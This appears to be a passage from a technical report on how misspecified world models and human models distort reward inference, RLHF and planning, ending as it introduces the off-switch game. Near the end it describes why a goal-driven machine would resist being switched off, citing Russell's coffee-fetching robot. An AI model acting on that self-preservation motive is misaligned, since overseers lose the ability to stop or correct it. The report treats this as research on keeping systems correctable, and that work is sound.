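Keeping imagined sequences short gives errors less time to build up. MBPO starts each short sequence from a situation the agent has actually encountered. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts some of its sequences close to the moments where a robot's attempts tend to fail. However, the agent cannot see past the end of a short sequence. Metaworld's official tasks put the goal 100 steps away, while the planner in Jia and colleagues' tests looked about 30 steps ahead. In all 44 of the planner's failures, the opening moves of an expert's solution scored no better under the model than the planner's own choices. Short sequences also don't help when the model is wrong from the first step.

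Another remedy is to penalise the agent for going where the model is unsure. Uncertainty is commonly measured by training several world models on the same data from different random starting points and seeing where they disagree. A method called MOReL goes further and treats any poorly known action as leading to a dead end. The agent then avoids unfamiliar situations, including good ones. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes why the uncertainty threshold is hard to set. A strict threshold discards useful experience, while a loose one lets the agent train on situations the model cannot predict.

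Disagreement between models shows where data are scarce, but it cannot show that the truth lies outside the model class. Ten copies of the bettor who can consider only 20% and 60% heads would all settle on 60% after a few hundred flips, and their agreement would look like certainty. World models with the same design can likewise agree because they share the same limitations. Ha and Schmidhuber had already noted that uncertainty estimates help but do not fully solve the problem.

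*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases its penalty for unreliable predictions on real outcomes. It replays recorded robot actions in the world model, compares the imagined video with the real one, and trains a separate network to predict how unreliable a new imagined video is. The agent's reward is then multiplied by 1 − αH, where H is the predicted unreliability, from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. This can catch errors that the world model could never represent, provided they resemble errors found in the replays. The best α was 0.3 on two groups of simulated tasks and 1 on a third. On a real humanoid robot, successes rose from 27 to 32 out of 40, but there were too few trials to rule out luck.

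People can also act as the outside check. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose showing them pairs of imagined sequences and asking which is more physically realistic, since anyone can see that walls are solid. The question is about realism because someone asked which sequence does the task better might prefer the shortcut through the wall. With 1,600 such judgements, the accuracy of a model of a small maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. These judgements came from a program that knew the true rules, so human judges may do less well. Learning a maze from scratch took about a million judgements, compared with a thousand recorded moves for ordinary training. The method chooses which pairs to show by looking for disagreement between models, so people are seldom asked about an error that all the models share.

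An agent can avoid much of the problem by staying close to recorded behaviour. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues averaged 30 similar human-made or scripted demonstrations without using the world model. This solved 127 tasks, while using the model to choose among the same demonstrations solved at most 87. But averaging needs many demonstrations of nearly the same task, and it fails where the path has to be precise.

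Collecting new data from the real environment is the most direct remedy, but also the most expensive on a physical robot. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) describes a robot arm that learned to move in front of a cube instead of grasping it, because the first world model handled that position badly. After the developers retrained the model on real attempts, the policy trained inside it learned to grasp the cube. The reward was still for completing the task, so this case passes the correction test more clearly than the Doom experiment.

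Jiang and colleagues combined new data with short sequences and a more stable simulator. Training in a learned simulator without these safeguards raised a Franka robot arm's success rate from 51% to 65%, while their full method raised it to 80%. On a less precise arm, the rate rose from 16% to 19% without the safeguards and to 29% with the full method. Because they also changed the simulator, the gains do not all come from the new data and short sequences.

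Comparing predictions with real outcomes can reveal any kind of error, including one outside the model class, but only in situations the agent has met. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) builds this limit into a test of whether to trust a world model for planning. The test weighs the model's error on its training data against how far the plan strays from those data and its predicted gain. A model can fail because its error is large or because the plan strays too far from the data.

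Retraining may not fix a known error in the simulator. If no model in the class matches the real environment, new data only move the simulator to the best fit for the latest situations, and an agent that searches the simulator's predictions for high reward will favour actions wherever those predictions are now too high.

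## Inferring what people want from what they do

When a robot arm misses a cube, anyone can see that its world model was wrong. An error about what a person wants is harder to find, because nobody can observe wants directly. Steinhardt and Evans focused on this problem in their 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning.

The method starts from a record of situations s and the actions a that a person took in them. The system gives each possible reward function R a prior probability and updates it with every action:

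P(R | record) ∝ P(R) · P(a₁ | s₁, R) · P(a₂ | s₂, R) · … · P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each factor P(a | s, R) is the probability that someone with reward function R would take action a in situation s. To calculate it, the system works out the best behaviour under R and usually allows for random mistakes. This step relies on the human model, so an error in that model changes what the system infers from every action.

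One of their examples is a person who walks to a café that has already closed. Suppose a system starts by treating coffee and a walk as equally likely goals. If it assumes that people know the opening hours, it might give someone who wants coffee a 2% chance of making this trip and someone who wants a walk a 20% chance. The trip then makes a walk ten times as likely as coffee to be the goal. If the system allows for people not knowing the hours, the first figure might rise to 60% while the second stays at 20%, which makes coffee three times as likely as a walk.

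People's beliefs are as hidden as their wants. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects.

Sometimes it is unclear what the action was. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reflects the pilot's values depends on what went on in his mind beforehand. Software that labels actions in video makes that judgement, which may be wrong, before reward inference begins.

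### Nine days to write a paper

Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and each day she either works or relaxes. The work lowers her total reward by 1. Finishing adds a reward R, which the system has to infer, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. If Alice were fully rational, she would do the work on the first day or not at all, depending on whether R is greater than 1.

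People often put off things they care about. A common explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which immediate costs and rewards weigh far more than slightly later ones. Suppose Alice gives tomorrow's costs half the weight of today's. Working today feels like losing 1 and working tomorrow like losing 0.5, so she waits. The next day she faces the same comparison and waits again. On the ninth day she can no longer put it off, and she works if the reward still feels worth more than 1.

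Steinhardt and Evans applied reward inference to an example in which Alice puts off a task until the last possible day. One version of the model assumed that she was rational apart from random slips, and it estimated both how often she slipped and R, her reward for doing the task. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability that R was less than 1, meaning that she did not care about the task. When she then did the task, the whole sequence was best explained in the model by a high rate of slips, and the estimate of R returned to roughly its value before the first day.

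That last step is wrong, though it can look like a sensible admission of uncertainty. Alice was not behaving randomly, since a person who acted at random would probably have started work well before the deadline. The formula included a slip rate to account for small mistakes, but here it was used to explain the one regular feature of her behaviour.

The second version allowed for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength as well as random slips, and it never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. This is close to a correction test, because changing only the human model removed the early mistake. However, no system acted on either estimate, and Steinhardt and Evans had themselves included the right explanation among the candidates. An assistant relying on the first version might have stopped reminding Alice about the paper on day six.

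### When the wrong theory predicts better

Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys the task will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model in which the person is working towards the goal could get all 100 right, but a small error about how the plan works could easily make it wrong on two or three days. A learner that picks the model with the best predictions would then pick the wrong one. The mistake becomes apparent when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the chosen model predicts that the person will ignore it and carry on with the boring task.

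Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the true theory should predict the finer details of behaviour better, since a student preparing for an exam reads differently from one reading for fun. They call this reasonable, but answer with a precedent from the study of language. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet programs that assumed trees predicted the next word less well than programs that treated text as a plain sequence. The trees mattered only in uncommon cases, which hardly affected the average score. A person's goals might likewise matter to only a few of their observable actions.

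The available data make long plans even harder to spot. Companies mostly hold short snapshots of many people, which have the same drawback as opinion polls that question different voters each time. A two-point rise in a candidate's support could mean that 2% of voters switched to her, or that 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. Some companies follow the same users for years, but only online, so their records might show a student reading course notes but not taking the exam.

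Steinhardt and Evans argue that a model can predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value. In their example, Bob, a long-term smoker, would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about his health or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking therefore predicts his behaviour correctly in a wide range of circumstances. Steinhardt and Evans still think an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments, and they conclude that standard inverse reinforcement learning would miss his true values even with unlimited data from varied situations.

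A sceptic could ask what it means to say that Bob does not value smoking if he would choose it every time. One reply is that people judge such cases from their own experience of addiction, and that choices made after long thought, expert advice or a trial period are better evidence of someone's values. This is plausible, but it requires another assumption about which choices count as well considered.

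### Mistakes about which options a person had

If a system wrongly assumes that a person can do something, it may infer, when they don't do it, that they prefer not to. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this kind of error, in which the system is wrong about the person's choice set, meaning the options they were choosing from.

Their example is a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller pack with more peanuts in it. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. For any number of options, the Boltzmann formula gives option c the probability

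P(c) = e^(β · r(c)) / Σ e^(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. For this shopper the set has one member, so the probability is 1 whatever they like, and the purchase reveals nothing about their tastes. A system that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues measured the harm from a robot being wrong about a person's options, using four small simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person showed the robot the best path they could, and the robot inferred how much the person minded lava and extra steps. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points. The robot's loss is how many fewer points it earned than a robot that knew the person's real options. Each row shows the average of 24 trials, and a negative loss means the mistake happened to help.

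| Robot's list of the person's options | Could the person choose the best path on either list? | Robot's confidence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | Mostly too high | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | Mostly too low | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some wrongly added | Yes | Mostly too high | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | Mostly too low | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some wrongly added | No | Varied | 2.06 |

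The mistakes did little harm on average when the best path was open to the person. When lists are only too short or only too long, the losses and gains provably cancel out if the person would choose the same path from either list and the two errors are equally likely. In every row, the mistakes caused no loss in the typical trial, because the robot's beliefs did not shift enough to change its route.

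The large average in the last row comes from a few severe failures, the worst of which lost 24.7 points. They happened when the person had only bad options and the robot's list included both the path they chose and better ones they could not have taken. In one example, the person could show only two poor paths and chose the one with slightly less lava. Every other path on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person preferred long paths through lava, when they wanted the opposite.

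A robot can at least tell that its list is wrong if the person does something that is not on it, and it can then act cautiously. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list, which makes the disastrous case less likely, and perhaps checking the list with the person. But the system in the peanut example had a complete list of what was on the shelf and still got the shopper's tastes backwards. In another of their tests, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might because "goal" suggests an end point. The robot's list contained just one extra path, which avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and this error led to a loss of 0.67 points.

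### Learning people's biases from data

Since nobody can list every human bias in advance, a system might learn them from behaviour instead. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, explain why guessing the biases is risky, using the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again.

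Learning a person's biases also requires assumptions, because behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how they plan, as a proof covered later in this report shows. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then tried adding either the assumption that the system knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or the assumption that the person is close to rational.

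The experiments used simulated people moving through small mazes with rewards in some squares. Some were rational, while others procrastinated, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping off course. Half of all the simulated people also chose their moves with some randomness. A neural network learned how each kind of person turned rewards into moves, and the system used it to infer the rewards in new mazes. The score is the share of the possible reward that a planner would collect by using the inferred rewards.

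| What the system assumed or learned | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed people are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the biases, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned the biases from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the biases with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last version learned almost nothing about the rewards but predicted people's moves better. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed in place, it correctly predicted a rational person's moves 72% of the time, against 64% for the version that started from a rational planner. Steinhardt and Evans described this danger, that a model can predict behaviour well without learning what people want.

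Because the neural network planned only approximately, the learned planners scored about 87% for a perfectly rational person, compared with 98.1% for an exact planner. Shah and colleagues judged that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning. But averaged over all the simulated people, the exact planner scored 71.9%, below both of the successful learned versions. It assumed that people were rational, and in these mazes misjudging their random errors did more damage than misjudging their biases. It scored between 87% and 99% on biased people who made no random errors, but 8.7% on an unbiased person who did make them.

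*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that wrongly assuming a person is rational can give a system a worse estimate of what they want than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. It also finds that a system with an accurate model of people's mistakes can learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one, because the mistakes people make depend on what they want.

Some people look irrational only because they are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves what an observer can learn from such a person. If the observer knows only that the viewer's choices get close to the best ones on average over time, it can do nearly as well as the viewer by copying their latest choice. But no method is guaranteed to work out how much better thrillers are than the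 alternatives, which an assistant would need to know to weigh thrillers against, say, a higher price. Estimating that difference takes a stronger assumption, for example that the viewer chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of their own tastes that become accurate over time.

### Progress by 2026

In their August 2026 survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust found "relatively little work" on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, which learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. A simplified model of people was good enough for suggesting routes. But they warn that a reward function that fits behaviour in one setting may fail in another, so a self-driving car that learned its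 rewards in a city might drive badly in the countryside.

Recent work has tried to model particular human limits. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends not to notice ice. They fitted standard inverse reinforcement learning to the driver's behaviour, allowing a bonus for driving on ice, but the best fit was poor. The resulting driver was more erratic, sometimes failed to reach its destination, and mostly drove over one of two ice patches that the original had driven over about equally often. The researchers' own method estimated what simulated drivers overlooked, and needed about 12 minutes of driving in scenes taken from real traffic. But it took the drivers' goals as known, which reward inference is supposed to find out, and the researchers have yet to test it on real people.

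Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested their method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. The method infers both a person's reward function and how far ahead they look, which can change from moment to moment. It predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9% for a standard method, and 71.8% of the drivers' actions, compared with 62.9%. The inferred foresight was also related to participants' own reports of anxiety and impulsiveness, so it probably captures something real about them. The method predicted actions better, but it is unclear whether it is better at finding out what people want, because the reward function it inferred was consistent with the standard method's.

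Horter and colleagues applied the idea to RLHF. They had a language model estimate how likely it was that a cognitive bias had produced each rating, and lowered β for the ratings likely to be biased so that they counted for less. They then trained a language model on simulated ratings, three-quarters of which favoured the biased answer. It chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. With the usual fixed β, training on the same ratings lowered the figure to about 1.7%.

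The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. The method also discounts biased ratings, whereas *Human irrationality* proposes that a system learn from them. And the judge has to know which answer is biased, which it can work out by arithmetic in the puzzle about Linda the bank teller but not in the case of Bob's cigarettes.

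## How much error in the model of human behaviour can be tolerated

Researchers can keep adding biases to their models of people, but no model will be complete. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how errors in the human model affect the inferred reward function. If small errors can badly distort the inferred reward function, the whole approach has a serious problem, because every human model contains small errors. If the inferred reward function improves steadily as the human model improves, then better models of people are worth building.

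They measured the error in the human model by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, and the error in the inferred reward function by the squared distance between its parameters and the true ones. A parameter here is a number such as how many points a goal is worth. They proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one.

### A tiny bias that misleads completely

To illustrate the discouraging theorem, they imagine a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. The person likes low numbers if a parameter θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. The system sees the person pick 1, assumes Boltzmann rationality and infers that θ is near 1.

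But suppose that people who like low numbers are a billion times more likely than the Boltzmann formula predicts to pick a number from a tiny interval around 1. A system that knew about this bias would infer from such a pick that θ is near 0. Yet if the interval is a trillionth wide, these people pick a number inside it only about once in 3,000 tries, and the KL divergence between their behaviour and the formula's predictions is below 0.01.

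The theorem covers any task with a continuous range of actions, any record of behaviour and any assumed human model. There could always be a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model, for whom every recorded action was the most likely one, and whose reward function is still so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues doubt that this happens in practice, because the person's bias would have to affect exactly the recorded actions. A person with such a bias would also rarely take those actions.

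### When the error stays in proportion

The encouraging theorem needs two assumptions. One is that a single reward function fits the record best. The other, called strong log-concavity, is roughly that the fit gets steadily and steeply worse as the parameters move away from their best values. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. Under these assumptions,

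average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

where θ* stands for the true parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones. D is the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person gets into, and c measures how steeply the fit falls away from its peak.

The system chooses the parameters that make its human model best predict the person's behaviour. With the true parameters, the model's predictions diverge from that behaviour by D, so the inferred parameters can reduce the divergence by at most D. Since the fit drops steeply away from its peak, parameters that fit almost as well as the best ones must be close to them. The bound applies to the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, so halving the bound on the distance requires reducing D to a quarter.

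Strong log-concavity can fail even in a simple task. In one three-by-three grid, moving up is best if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Someone who moves up could therefore have a low or a high reward.

The theorem also leaves open how large the error is in practice. For a person who is more short-sighted than the model assumes, Hong and colleagues proved that

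D ≤ 2 · |A| · r · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

|A| is the number of actions, r is the largest reward, and γ is the discount rate, the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The person's rate is γ* and the assumed rate is γ̃. Their test grid had five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount rate of 0.98. If a person used 0.97, the formula would allow a divergence of up to 500, but the 60% coin model diverged from the truth by only 0.046. The error is proportional to the mistake, but the bound is far too loose to show that the error is small.

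Their experiments were more encouraging. Simulated people crossed three small grids containing a goal worth 3 points, a nearer stopping place worth 1, and lava that trapped anyone who entered it. The system had to infer the value of the goal. On 30% of moves, the people went in a different direction from the one they intended. Some underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted and settled for the stopping place. In all three grids, when the model differed only slightly from the person, the error in the inferred value of the goal was also small. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, where the system had to infer the pad's position from simulated pilots who misjudged how strongly their thrusters pushed or had not finished learning to fly.

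Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-perfect player and gradually mixed in the imitation. As the model became more like the real players, the error in the inferred target position fell without sudden jumps. But the system had only one number to infer, and the improved models were built to move closer to the players' behaviour.

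### Which errors the standard human models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define when a model of human behaviour is robust to misspecification. Let f be the system's model of the person and g the person's actual behaviour, where each maps a reward function to behaviour. If the person's reward function is R*, the system observes g(R*). Given unlimited data, it settles on some reward function R′ that explains this behaviour under its own model, so f(R′) = g(R*). The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every such R′ is close enough to R*, whatever R* is. The definition also requires that f can account for any behaviour g produces, and that the system would infer a reward function close enough to R* if f were correct.

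They used two standards of "close enough". Under one, R′ and R* must have the same best policies. Under the stricter one, R′ and R* must rank all policies in the same order.

One of their theorems concerns the best policies. Suppose that f gives every action a positive probability in every situation, makes the best actions the most probable, and can produce any policy that gives every action a positive probability. Then f is robust to misspecification with g if and only if g differs from f and meets the first two of these conditions. Boltzmann rationality meets all three.

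Suppose option A is worth 2 points more than option B, and the system assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. It predicts that the person will pick A 88% of the time, but the person actually picks the better option 60% of the time, however large the difference. The system infers that A is better by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, which is too small, but it still chooses A. If a bias lowers the person's choices of A to 45%, the system infers that B is better by 0.2 points. The model of the person can be wrong by any amount without changing the best choice, as long as the person still picks A more than half the time. The raters in the Linda puzzle were well past that limit, since 80% of them preferred the wrong answer.

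With three options, identifying the best one no longer guarantees the right ranking. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but C has the brightest packaging, so a shopper picks A 50% of the time, C 30% and B 20%. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly buy A, but if A sells out it will buy C instead of B.

| Assumed human model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
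|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None; the ranking can be wrong even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy (people seek reward but also keep their choices as random as possible) | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

A wrong β is harmless because behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward. Doubling a person's β has the same effect as doubling all their rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to extend its guarantees to people whose behaviour fits a reward function close to their true one.

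### A slightly wrong discount rate

Skalse and Abate also found in 2022 that none of the standard models of human behaviour can guarantee that a system identifies the best policies if it has the wrong discount rate or a wrong model of how actions affect the environment. They presumed that a nearly correct discount rate or environment model would give nearly correct results, but left the question open.

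*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far the inferred reward function is from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 for most pairs. The paper proves that in any environment where actions affect what happens next, even the smallest error in the discount rate can leave the inferred reward function at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one.

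The reason is that rewards at different times can almost cancel out. Suppose someone can take a difficult course or stay at home, which is worth 0. The course takes effort worth −91 points now and brings 100 points next year. Their discount rate is 0.95, so the course is worth −91 + 95 = 4 points and they take it. A system that assumes a rate of 0.90 looks for a reward function that makes the course worth 4 points at that rate. One such function gives the course 94 points now and −100 next year, since 94 − 90 = 4. At the person's real rate, that function would make the course worth −1, and they would stay at home. If the system had assumed 0.95, the timing of the rewards might still be uncertain, but every reward function that fitted would make the course better than staying at home by 4 points.

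If the assumed rate were 0.949, the same reversal would need a reward next year with a magnitude of more than 4,000 points. The theorem allows this because it does not limit the size of the cancelling rewards.

Errors about the environment work in a similar way. On a slippery floor, a step to the right might land straight to the right or on either diagonal, each with probability one third. One reward function gives the walker 1 point for landing anywhere to the right. Another takes away 1 point for landing straight to the right and gives 2 points for landing on a diagonal. Both give an average of 1 point per step to the right, so they lead to the same behaviour. A system that believes the floor isn't slippery may infer that the walker likes landing straight to the right, which is the only result they dislike under the second reward function.

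Even a small change in observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. A person with β = 1 who prefers A to B by 0.02 points picks A 50.5% of the time, while one who prefers B by the same amount picks A 49.5% of the time. Skalse and Abate proved that the problem also arises among reward functions of any fixed size, so ignoring people who are nearly indifferent doesn't solve it.

Some errors fade over time. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulated an observer who watches someone learn which of four options is best, but who is wrong about the learner's initial uncertainty. The observer's errors were largest at the start and generally shrank over 2,000 rounds, because the learner's initial beliefs mattered less with experience.

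### When irrational people are easier to understand

*Human irrationality* found that irrational people can reveal more about their preferences than rational ones. This held for seven of the eight kinds of irrationality it simulated, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, but the system had to know both the kind of irrationality and its strength. A rational person always picks the better of two options, so their choices don't show whether it is better by 1 point or by 4. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks the better option 73% of the time when the gap is 1 point and 98% of the time when it is 4.

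In a driving simulation, the driver had one of four possible sets of preferences, some of which put more weight on speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, they merged into traffic whatever their preferences, and the system inferring those preferences typically gave the true set a probability of 25%, the same as guessing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, a strong preference for speed made them overtake by going off the road, and the typical probability rose to 50%.

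Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they do not plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. Knowing the kind of irrationality but not its strength often gave better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed planning limit and a low discount rate, gave better results than the Boltzmann assumption.

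*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns directly from examples how behaviour relates to rewards, without having to specify the kind of irrationality. As in Shah and colleagues' mazes, the difficulty is then finding examples where what the person wanted is already known.

### Where the results conflict

The theorems about the discount rate reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues proved that a wrong rate causes an error at most proportional to the mistake, while Skalse and Abate proved that even the smallest mistake can cause a large error. In Hong and colleagues' grids, the value of the goal was the only unknown, so the system could not confuse effort now and reward later with pleasure now and pain later. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, and one bad case is enough to break their guarantee. *Human irrationality* averaged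 its results over a short list of possible reward functions, which helps to explain why a wrong strength did so little harm there.

The two analyses also measure error differently. On Hong and colleagues' measure, preferring A by 0.02 points is almost the same as preferring B by 0.02 points. On Skalse and Abate's measure, the two are as far apart as possible. If the system only chooses between A and B, the person loses only 0.02 points from a mistake, and Skalse and Abate's measure seems too strict. But rewards that almost cancel in one environment may not cancel in another, and people use reward inference partly so that a system can act in new environments. Hong and colleagues accept that some environments would amplify small errors, so they do not bound how badly a system might perform.

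The remaining disagreement is about which assumptions fit real problems. Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases several reward functions fit the data equally well, and that nobody has shown that strong log-concavity is typical. They also acknowledge that their own analysis covers the worst case, and that a system might do well for most reward functions. Limiting the system to plausible reward functions might remove the bad cases, but only if the true reward function is still among them. No experiment has settled this, since Hong and colleagues' test with human players had one unknown number and Skalse and Abate's results are proofs.

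How much accuracy a system needs also depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a system that only has to imitate someone can use a wrong reward function, as long as that function helps it imitate them.

A system that searches hard for the best outcome needs a more accurate model. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction with two switches, which give four possible settings. People rate three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, 0. An agent could agree with the first three ratings but rate the crash 1, and so choose it. The paper proves that if people value some outcomes more than others and consider none perfect, a test of how often the agent agrees with them rules out every such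 catastrophe only if it demands agreement on every outcome. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and an agent that rates 99.9% of them correctly could still choose the worst. The proof shows that such agents can pass the test, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce them. One remedy the paper suggests is to have the agent pick at random from its top-rated options instead of always taking the highest.

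### Human feedback on language models

The Boltzmann formula that RLHF applies to raters' comparisons is known in statistics as the Bradley-Terry model. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that its predictions are sensitive to small changes in the fitted percentages when raters nearly always agree. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer C 99% of the time, and C to answer B only 2% of the time. If training sets the preference for A over C at 99.99%, the formula predicts that raters prefer A to B 99.5% of the time, but if training sets it at 98.01%, the prediction is 50%. Both fitted values are within one percentage point of the data, but near certainty a small change in the percentage is a large change in the reward gap between A and C, here from 9.2 points to 3.9.

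In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), Xu, Ye and colleagues found that many training methods are highly sensitive to errors in the preference model. Their method also uses a reference policy, which describes how the compared answers were generated. With enough data, the method reaches the right result if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct.

Some errors in feedback do limited harm. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) studies raters who judge an action by what they expect the system to do afterwards. If a wrong expectation makes them misjudge a single action by δ, then under the paper's assumptions the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1 point.

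If feedback is wrong throughout some set of situations, for example because raters see only part of what a system did, the loss can persist. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers two reward functions that differ only in those situations. With a limited number of questions, no method can reliably tell them apart, even if it chooses each question based on earlier answers. This limit no longer applies if the developers know which situations are affected and can direct questions there. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, lists determining when it is safe to optimise an imperfect reward model among the field's most important open problems.

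The Bradley-Terry formula can mislead even when raters are unbiased. Suppose a judge sees what happened, always prefers a correct prediction to a wrong one, and tosses a coin if both are wrong. Outcome A happens 70% of the time, B 30% and C never. The judge prefers A to C 85% of the time, which is the 70% of cases where A happened plus half of the rest. By the same reasoning, the judge prefers B to C 65% of the time. Under the formula, C can only win comparisons if it sometimes happens, so the best fit to all the comparisons gives C a probability of about 12%.

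*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports a larger distortion. The researchers started with a language model that accurately predicted the results of a simulated push, and trained it on comparisons from a truthful judge. Training moved 27 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred. The shift did not appear when they kept the same comparisons but replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with one that matched the judge's actual rule. This is a clean test of the correction, but human raters, unlike this judge, do not follow a known rule. The average loss was small, under one percentage point, unless the impossible outcomes were hazards. In that case, the system rejected safe actions because it expected accidents that could not happen.

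## Whether a robot lets itself be switched off when its model of people is wrong

People could tolerate many errors in reward inference if they could always stop a system that had misjudged them. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that humans might keep machines under control by turning off the power at strategic moments. But almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to stay on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

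To get round this, Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others at Berkeley proposed designing a machine to do what a person wants, rather than pursue a fixed objective. The machine would be unsure what she wants and would treat her behaviour as evidence. If she reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the machine was about to do something she would dislike, so stopping serves its aim. A power cut caused by lightning would not be evidence of this. The proposal needs no special rule about switches, and it works even if the machine is already fairly sure that its plan is good. Russell has argued that it could form the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI.

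### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the idea to a single decision. A robot is considering an action but does not know its value to a person. It can act straight away, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the switch. The game belongs to a family now called assistance games, originally cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows at the start.

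Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, and that the person always judges correctly.

- Acting is worth 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · (−2) = −0.2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.6, because the person allows the action only when it is good.

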